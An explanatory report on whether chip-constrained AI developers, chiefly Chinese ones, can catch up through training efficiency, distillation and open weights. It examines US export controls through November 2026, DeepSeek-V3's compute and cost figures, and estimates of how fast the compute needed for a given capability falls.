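# How far AI developers with few chips can catch up: training efficiency, distillation and open weights

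## Chips, capability and three ways to catch up

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need very large numbers of specialised chips to build and run. American companies own most of the world's supply of these chips, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted which of them Chinese companies may buy. Chinese developers have nonetheless stayed fairly close to the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, a statement to a US House committee, Chan (2026) put their best models "several months or more" behind the American ones.

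Besides getting more chips, a developer with few chips can train more efficiently, train on the output of stronger models (distillation), or build on a model whose parameters someone else has published (open weights).

### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, chunks about the length of a short word, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code through the model. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions.

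Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. It usually begins with fine-tuning, which is more next-token training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check or a second model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, developers have used reinforcement learning to get models to write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer.

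Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same chips as training. A developer with few chips therefore has to choose between serving its current users and training its next model.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A rule of thumb gives it for pretraining:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, because the chips multiply each parameter by an input and add up the results. To learn from the token, the algorithm works backwards through the model, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The rule counts only active parameters because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. It leaves out the extra compute needed for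 long texts, and it fits reinforcement learning badly, since much of the compute there goes to generating attempts.

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for comparison, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job might get 40% of that. At that rate, the run would take about 174,000 chip-days, which is 17 days on 10,000 chips or nearly eight months on 750.

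Developers spend more on training compute because it tends to produce more capable models. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows. In their fit, the error shrank with roughly the 0.05th power of compute, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. Models with slightly lower prediction error have been much better at translation, coding and reasoning. These curves are fits to past experiments, however, and the link between prediction error and useful ability is less reliable than the link between compute and prediction error.

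A model's capability also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a unit of compute produces with the methods and data in use. Compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency is called effective compute. A developer with a tenth of a rival's chips can in principle match it by being ten times as efficient, but the rival can usually adopt the same methods. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes Claude, calls algorithmic improvements "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", because finding them takes many experiments and experiments take chips. Anthropic sells frontier models and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still reasonable when applied to catching up with a moving frontier, but it is much weaker against the claim that a developer with fewer chips can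 reach the level the frontier was at a year or two ago.

### The three routes

Training efficiency lets developers use less compute, often by shrinking one of the terms in the rule above. Mixture-of-experts designs, which Chinese developers use heavily according to Chan, cut the number of active parameters while keeping the total large. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers, have also reworked the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones and needs more compute as the text gets longer. Other developers store parameters as 4-bit numbers so that a given chip can run a bigger model, though taking this too far reduces quality. Better data also helps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits careful data selection and cleaning for the performance of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which scores comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times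 fewer parameters. That comparison covers only some benchmarks and doesn't measure training compute.

Distillation mainly replaces data and experimentation. A stronger "teacher" model writes answers, plans or code, and the developer trains a "student" on them, so the developer doesn't have to pay experts for examples or find out by trial and error what good ones look like. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a typical small case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Generously assuming 5,000 tokens per example, one pass through them would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one part in 250,000 of the made-up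 pretraining run above. That estimate excludes the compute used to pretrain the 72-billion-parameter student.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan also thinks distillation cannot explain all of the progress. Most public figures on the scale of distillation are allegations by the American companies whose models were distilled, and nobody has published a measurement of how much capability it added.

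Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, then run and adapt the model without paying to train it from scratch. They still have to pay for inference, and that cost matters more than it used to. In Froman's interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is too large for an ordinary desktop computer and has to run on advanced chips in data centres. This route also depends on someone continuing to publish weights, and Anthropic reports that Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models to themselves.

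### The chip deficit

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. These are the newest national figures, dating from October 2026, and they rest largely on customs records.

Absolute numbers are rougher. They are usually given in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Stanford HAI estimates the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the two figures describe the same stock, the five hold about 12 million. They do not use all of it for their own models, and OpenAI and Anthropic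 rent most of their compute from cloud companies like these.

The best way to estimate China's total compute is from the number of smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. That implies a total of around 2 million, a sixth of what the five American companies own. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total could be much lower or higher. Epoch AI counted only chips that physically entered China, so the total also excludes the large number that Chinese companies rent abroad.

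The gap is even wider between single sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. On paper, Horinger could finish the hypothetical run above in a little over two days. So a Chinese developer with access to a site like that can train a large model, but it lacks the capacity to match the largest American runs while also running as many experiments and serving as many users.

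Chinese chip production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The 2028 figure multiplies two projected advantages for Nvidia, which would have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside the processor) and get 9 times as much compute out of each gigabyte. Chan is more impressed by the growth in Chinese output. Huawei planned 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips for 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, planned 500,000 of its own. Both views can be right, because China's output can grow quickly while its share shrinks.

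Some of the chip deficit is due to a lack of money. Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lifting every export control would therefore not give Chinese firms as many chips as American firms have.

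### Export controls from the H800 to November 2026

The United States introduced its first sweeping chip export controls on 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips, which fell just below the limits. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules to catch such products, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

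The Biden administration had written a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required export licences worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, a Reuters explainer, says the resulting gap led to the growth of data centres in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not import.

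In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best, under licences that the Commerce Department grants case by case. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips that Nvidia and AMD had sought licences to sell to Chinese companies, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so delivery of all the approved chips would have raised China's total by nearly half.

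Very little of this arrived at first. A US official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, was also holding back imports. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

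On 16 November 2026 BIS turned to the rented chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the terms:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China (or certain other countries) access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the equivalent as about 750 H100s.
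- Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence as well, unless the customer is American and its supplier reports the sale.
- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone, and with it a control on exporting model weights.

The hypothetical training run above would take most of a year on 750 chips. The threshold therefore allows fine-tuning and small models but very little frontier pretraining. This holds only if data centres identify their customers and a company cannot spread its work across many unconnected sites.

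The rule took effect on 19 November. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200-class chips to China. izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, relaying Reuters, reports sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October and none in the company's forecast. Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether the stop was permanent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The following week Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips to China. The argument continued in Congress in early December, when a House committee disclosed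 that Alibaba and ByteDance had commented on the draft licence conditions for the H200, as Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reported.

### What this has to do with a halt

In AI governance, a halt is an agreed stop to training more capable general AI systems, usually enforced by limits on chips and training compute. If the leading states agreed to a halt and some other states did not, those other states would still have their existing chips, plus any they could make, smuggle or rent. How far could they catch up using those chips?

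Under normal competition, the frontier keeps advancing, and the leaders also benefit from much of the efficiency progress that a trailing developer makes. During a halt, the frontier would stop advancing, so the same progress would bring the trailing developer closer to it every year and might eventually take it past. But a halt would also cut off the supply of new, stronger models to distil or download.

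The answer also affects whether anyone would agree to a halt. McGuire told Froman that as long as China remains close behind, it will be extremely difficult politically, and perhaps unwise, for the United States to accept rules that let China narrow the gap. He was talking about ordinary safety regulation, and a halt would require considerably more.

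## DeepSeek-V3: training a strong model on restricted chips

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in May 2023. In December 2024 it published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the best American chat models on many benchmarks. DeepSeek put the cost of training the model at $5.6 million. It used 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's export version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company's engineers fitted the design to the hardware.

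The benchmark results are DeepSeek's own. V3 scored 90.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, against 78.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 74.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It fixed 42.0% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, against 50.8% for Claude and 38.8% for GPT-4o, and it trailed both on short factual questions in English. Some of V3's lead in mathematics came from post-training on examples that DeepSeek had generated with an internal version of its reasoning model, R1. Training V3's predecessor on similar examples raised its MATH-500 score from 74.6% to 83.2% and doubled the length of its answers.

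### Using 37 billion of 671 billion parameters

A language model is a stack of layers, and V3 has 61. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) separately. In a dense model, every token passes through all of that network. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer after the first three instead has 257 much smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only nine of them.

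A small router scores each of 256 experts by comparing the token's vector with a learned vector for that expert, then selects the eight with the highest scores. The layer adds the outputs of those eight, weighted by their scores, to the output of one shared expert that processes every token.

V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Most of the parameters are in the experts, each of which consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters. The 58 layers with experts hold about 656 billion expert parameters, of which a given token uses 23 billion. Attention and the other parts account for the rest. Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, according to Zhao and colleagues, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's dense Qwen2.5-72B and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. The design does not save memory, because the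 chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters.

Routers can fail in a well-known way by sending most tokens to a few experts, so that the other experts learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that counts only when the router picks its top eight experts. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. DeepSeek compared the two methods on a 229-billion-parameter model. With the bonus, the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 40.2% to 46.3%, while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 68.3% to 67.2%. DeepSeek does not report repeat runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

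### Smaller caches and smaller numbers

When a model generates text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. The attention mechanism in each layer is made up of parallel units called heads, and each head needs its own pair. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

V3 has 128 heads per layer with 128 numbers in each vector, so ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token per layer. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores 576. Of these, 512 form a compressed vector from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values for every head, and the other 64 carry information about the token's position. At two bytes per number:

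576 numbers × 61 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 70 KB per token

Llama 3.1 405B, which saves memory by sharing keys and values among groups of attention heads, needs 516 KB of cache per token. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs 9 GB and Llama needs 66 GB. The smaller cache makes V3 cheaper to run, including when it generates attempts during reinforcement learning, but does little to reduce the cost of pretraining, which doesn't use such a cache.

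DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit number format, rather than the more common 16-bit formats. An 8-bit number takes half the memory and half the time to send, and the H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast. But eight bits can represent at most 256 values. Software normally scales a whole table of numbers to fit the range, so one unusually large entry can push the rest towards zero. DeepSeek instead scaled small groups of numbers separately, using strips of 128 for the intermediate results that pass between layers and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

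The chip introduced another error. Multiplying matrices means adding up thousands of products, and in 8-bit mode the H800 keeps the running total to only about 14 bits. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the total to a 32-bit register after every 128 products. It also keeps sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the router, at higher precision. In trial runs with models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

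Using 8 bits doubles the theoretical speed of the operations it applies to, but the gain over a whole training run is smaller because only part of the calculation uses 8 bits, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out. It may not have given DeepSeek an advantage over American companies. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the leading American developers had already been training in 8 bits for some time.

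DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict two tokens ahead. An extra layer at the end of the model takes the main model's internal state and the next token, and predicts the token after that. Its errors count towards the training objective at a reduced weight, so each token gives the model more to learn from. In a test on a 229-billion-parameter model, this method raised the HumanEval score from 44.5% to 53.7%, but it barely changed the error in predicting text and slightly lowered the MMLU score, so it is hard to say how much compute it saved. The benefit at inference is clearer. The extra layer drafts a second token for the main model to check, and 85% to 90% of these drafts are correct, which lets V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast.

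### Working around slow links

Mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but adds traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. In each of those layers, every token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back.

The export limits slowed communication between chips. The link between chips in the same server runs at 900 GB per second on an H100 and 400 on an H800, counting both directions. Zhao and colleagues found that in practice an H800 could send about 160 GB per second to chips in its own server and about 40 to chips in other servers. Communication took roughly as long as computation, so the run would have taken about twice as long if the chips had waited for each transfer to finish.

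DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, keeps the chips busy during transfers. It divides the model's layers into 16 stages on different chips and feeds small batches of text through the stages from both ends at once. Each chip can then compute on one batch while another batch's data is in transit. The method requires two copies of the parameters, and chips were still idle for about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step.

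DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. For each token, the router can pick experts on at most four of the eight servers. The token crosses the slow link to each of those servers once, so it makes at most four slow crossings instead of up to eight. Faster links inside each server then carry it to the right chips. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits individual matrix multiplications across chips, because it depends on fast links within a server.

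Even with these measures, DeepSeek used up to 20 of the 132 processing cores on each H800 to move data during training. The export limits caused only part of this loss of up to 15% of the cores, since clusters of H100s use similar links between servers.

### Checking the compute figure

By the rule of thumb for pretraining, V3 took:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

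DeepSeek reports that pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), or 54 days on 2,048 chips. To finish the training computation in that many GPU-hours, or 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak rate as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ in 16-bit mode and twice that in 8-bit mode, and the H800 has the same computing power. V3's chips therefore ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak.

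Zhao and colleagues report 39% of the 16-bit peak. Their figure is higher because their 250 billion operations per token include the work of relating tokens to each other, which the rule of thumb leaves out. Using 250 billion instead of 6 × 37 billion in the calculation also gives 39%. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* gives about 23% of the 8-bit peak because it assumes a slower version of the H800 than Zhao and colleagues describe.

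These percentages are unremarkable, so DeepSeek would not have needed secret chips or implausible efficiency to do the run it described. However, the numbers all come from DeepSeek, so they are not independent evidence. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published weights but not the tokens used in training.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is the natural comparison because Meta published the model's training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When V3 came out, the programmer Simon Willison compared its total GPU-hours with Meta's 30.84 million. The scores below come from DeepSeek's tests of the base models, before any post-training.

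| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU-hours, all stages | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) |
| Share of 16-bit peak, by the same rule | 35% | 35% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 61.6% | 49.0% |
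| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2% | 54.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Error in predicting mixed text (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 |

V3 used 11.6 times less compute, almost entirely because it had 11 times fewer active parameters. DeepSeek got no more arithmetic out of each chip-hour than Meta did. 8-bit training and DualPipe seem to have kept a sparse model on slow links running as fast, per chip, as a dense model on unrestricted H100s. The two shares match partly by coincidence, since Meta put its own figure for the main phase of the run at about 40%.

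V3 is well ahead of Llama in mathematics and programming, but Llama is marginally better at predicting ordinary text and scores higher on two of the reading comprehension tests. Some of V3's lead reflects its training data, in which DeepSeek had increased the proportion of mathematics and code. A cautious reading is that V3 equalled Llama overall with about a twelfth of the compute.

Patel and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek also trained on output from stronger models made by OpenAI, but they don't estimate how much output it used or what difference this made.

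### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The headline figure is a multiplication. DeepSeek added 119,000 GPU-hours for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training to the pretraining total, which makes 2.788 million, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, the cost of collecting data and any abandoned attempts. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version during the final run.

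In published experiments, DeepSeek trained models of about 230 billion parameters to compare 8-bit with 16-bit arithmetic, two-token with one-token prediction, and its router bonus with the usual penalty. If each comparison took two runs, the three comparisons used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in total, or 16% as much as training V3. DeepSeek presumably ran many other experiments that it did not publish. According to Patel and colleagues, for instance, a team spent several months working on multi-head latent attention.

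DeepSeek did not rent its chips. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of 50,000 chips of the H100's generation at around $1 billion. At that price, the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would have cost about $41 million, before buildings or power.

Patel and colleagues made the best-known outside estimate of the company's total resources. They believe that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 chips of this generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the rest were presumably H20s, the weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. Patel and colleagues estimate that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s, the previous generation, in 2021, before the restrictions began.

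These numbers are uncertain. SemiAnalysis presents them as what its analysts "believe", and notes that the two companies shared the chips and kept them in different places. Amodei also uses the figure of 50,000, but he took it from SemiAnalysis and warned that it might not be true, so there is still only one estimate. The 10,000 H100s are the most doubtful part. The United States had never allowed their sale to China, so DeepSeek could only have got them through smuggling, but Nvidia stated that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export controls.

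If the estimate is even roughly right, V3's final run used a very small part of DeepSeek's computing capacity. It took 1.6% of the hours that 20,000 H800s and H100s could supply in a year. Amodei guessed that the major American AI companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek at the time. On that view, V3 shows how few chips a *single training run* can need once a well-equipped company has worked out the method, but it is a poor example of what a developer with few chips can do.

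The $5.6 million should be compared with the cost of other final training runs, rather than with the billions of dollars that American companies raise, which also pay for research, staff and serving users. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", which makes V3 several times cheaper.

### The dispute over export controls

V3 got little public attention until DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Nvidia's shares then fell by about 17%, and commentators asked whether the export controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI by pushing Chinese engineers to do more with limited computing power. It also argued that overly broad controls would cost American companies sales without doing much for American leadership.

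Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek and supports the chip export controls, replied that V3 was roughly what anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should by then have cost three to four times less to train. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by the equivalent of about a factor of two in training cost, so a model of its quality would have been on trend even at an eighth of their cost.

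This argument depends on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training cost and Amodei's discount for V3's lower quality, neither of which anyone outside Anthropic can check. With the discount, V3 was on trend or behind it if Sonnet cost less than about $45 million, eight times V3's cost. "A few $10M's" probably means it did. Without the discount, the expected saving would be only threefold or fourfold, and V3 would be ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $22 million. Amodei called his discount generous to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's own benchmarks, on which V3 beats GPT-4o more often than not, suggest that it might have been too large.

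Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, V3 looks much better than the trend. If compute requirements fall fourfold a year, they fall by less than a factor of two over the five months between the releases, but V3 used 11.6 times less compute. Llama is a weak baseline, though, because Meta deliberately kept to a standard dense design, and its paper credits the model's improvement mainly to better data and larger scale. Epoch AI found a similar pattern with the smaller Llama 3 70B, which used about twice V3's compute and performed significantly worse, and attributed the difference to architectural innovations that Llama lacked. V3 was therefore a big step forward in published efficiency, but it is unclear whether it was ahead of what the closed American developers were doing privately, because they do not disclose their training compute.

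The timing of the chip purchases supports Amodei's argument. Nvidia could sell H800s to China until the rules changed in October 2023, and he thinks DeepSeek's probably shipped before then. V3 is therefore evidence about the 2022 rules, which allowed a chip with an H100's full computing power as long as its links to other chips were slow enough. Those rules worked poorly in this case, because DeepSeek found ways to work around the slow links. V3 is much weaker evidence about the later rules, which also restrict computing power.

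It is harder to tell whether the controls made DeepSeek more inventive. DualPipe and the four-server limit on routing were responses to slow links. Mixture of experts, which produced most of the saving, increases traffic between chips, so slow links were a reason to avoid it, although a general shortage of chips would have been a reason to use it. But the same methods also save money for a company with plenty of chips, and Amodei expected American developers to spend the savings on training better models. Patel and colleagues thought that Western companies would almost immediately copy anything DeepSeek published.

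In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet An Yong, translated by MR Online, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. He had an interest in the embargo ending, but his engineers later gave a concrete example of a chip shortfall. They had designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed only a little over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues blame on "policy and regulatory constraints". With all 16,384 chips running at the same speed, DeepSeek could have done about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 54 days, two-thirds of what Meta used to train Llama.

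This account is hard to reconcile with the estimate that DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Either the estimate is too high, or most of those chips were elsewhere, doing other work. Either way, the controls probably kept DeepSeek from training a larger model, which contradicts Amodei's claim that it was not substantially more resource-constrained than American companies.

Amodei's case for the controls was mostly about later models. He argued that they were meant to keep China from getting millions of chips, not a few tens of thousands. A training run the size of V3's is very hard to prevent by limiting chip numbers, since even 1,000 H100s would finish it in under four months at the speed DeepSeek achieved.

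## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Researchers need many models and several years of data to estimate how fast compute requirements usually fall. DeepSeek-V3's twelvefold compute saving over Llama 3.1 405B in five months is equivalent to a fall of more than 300-fold a year, but Llama was a weak baseline. Researchers' estimates of the usual rate run from under 2× to 60× a year, partly because the estimates measure different things.

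*Catch-up algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. If a capability took 10²⁵ FLOP to reach last year and takes 10²⁴ now, catch-up progress was 10×. *Frontier progress* is how much improvements in methods and data help the leading developers reach capabilities that no model has had before.

Researchers can measure catch-up progress directly if they know when each model came out, how much compute it took and how well it performs. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires estimating how well a model that nobody trained would have performed, for example one that combined 2023's methods with 2026's compute. Researchers usually extrapolate from models of different sizes trained with the same methods.

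Catch-up progress is probably faster than progress at the frontier. Later developers know that the goal is reachable, and they can copy published methods and train on the first model's output. In a 2026 review, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that has never used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation would let it reproduce its best model with less compute, but would not give it a better model for the same 10²⁵ FLOP. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest in *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, that progress may be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at creating new ones. Effective compute hides this difference because it combines both kinds of progress into one multiplier.

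### The 3× and 6× estimates

The standard historical figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covered 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. Of these, 103 were transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, and most of the rest were older recurrent networks. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model relating each system's error in predicting text to its size, training data and date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error fell by about 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× after a later update of the data.

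This estimate covers only pretraining and stops before the first reasoning models. It also assumes all developers were equally efficient at any one date, which Anson Ho, its lead author, now calls clearly false. He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that this assumption might make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

Benchmarks are closer to what people want from a model than prediction error is, but the best models score near 100% on most of them within a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) got around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. In their statistical model, a system's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The expected score is 50% when the two are equal and follows an S-shaped curve as the gap changes. They estimated the capabilities and difficulties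 together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

They then related capability *C* to training compute *F*:

C = a × ln F + b

Here *a* is how much capability a developer gains from extra compute with an unchanged recipe, and *b* is the quality of the recipe. To find *a*, they used the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, each with four models of different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To stay at the same capability while *b* rises by that much, ln *F* can fall by 0.297 / 0.168, so:

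yearly gain = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The range is 1× to 50×, mainly because the three families give different values of *a*. Llama 2 gives 0.20 and a gain of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a gain of 20×. When *a* is smaller, extra compute explains less of the past improvement, so the calculation attributes more of it to better methods. The estimate for the whole industry therefore depends largely on twelve models from one company. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it.

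The 6× figure is for models at the frontier of capability. Following the models with the best recipe for their date, whatever their size, gives 9×. The most direct measure of catch-up progress comes from finding later models that reached the same capability with less compute. This gives a median of about 10× a year, but individual results range from 2× to 400×, and the paper reports the method in an appendix as unreliable.

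### MIRI's 16× to 60×

Aaron Scher thought that the direct method should come first. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates a halt, and published his analysis as *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It works as follows:

1. Take models from 2023 to 2025 with a reasonably confident Epoch AI estimate of training compute and a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
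2. Choose a threshold, such as a score of 30, and discard the models below it.
3. Of the rest, keep only the record-setters, meaning those that used less compute than every earlier model at or above the threshold.
4. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly fall.
5. Repeat for every fifth score from 5 to 60.

The median of the twelve slopes was 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16×. Scher's mean, weighted by how much he trusted each line, was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

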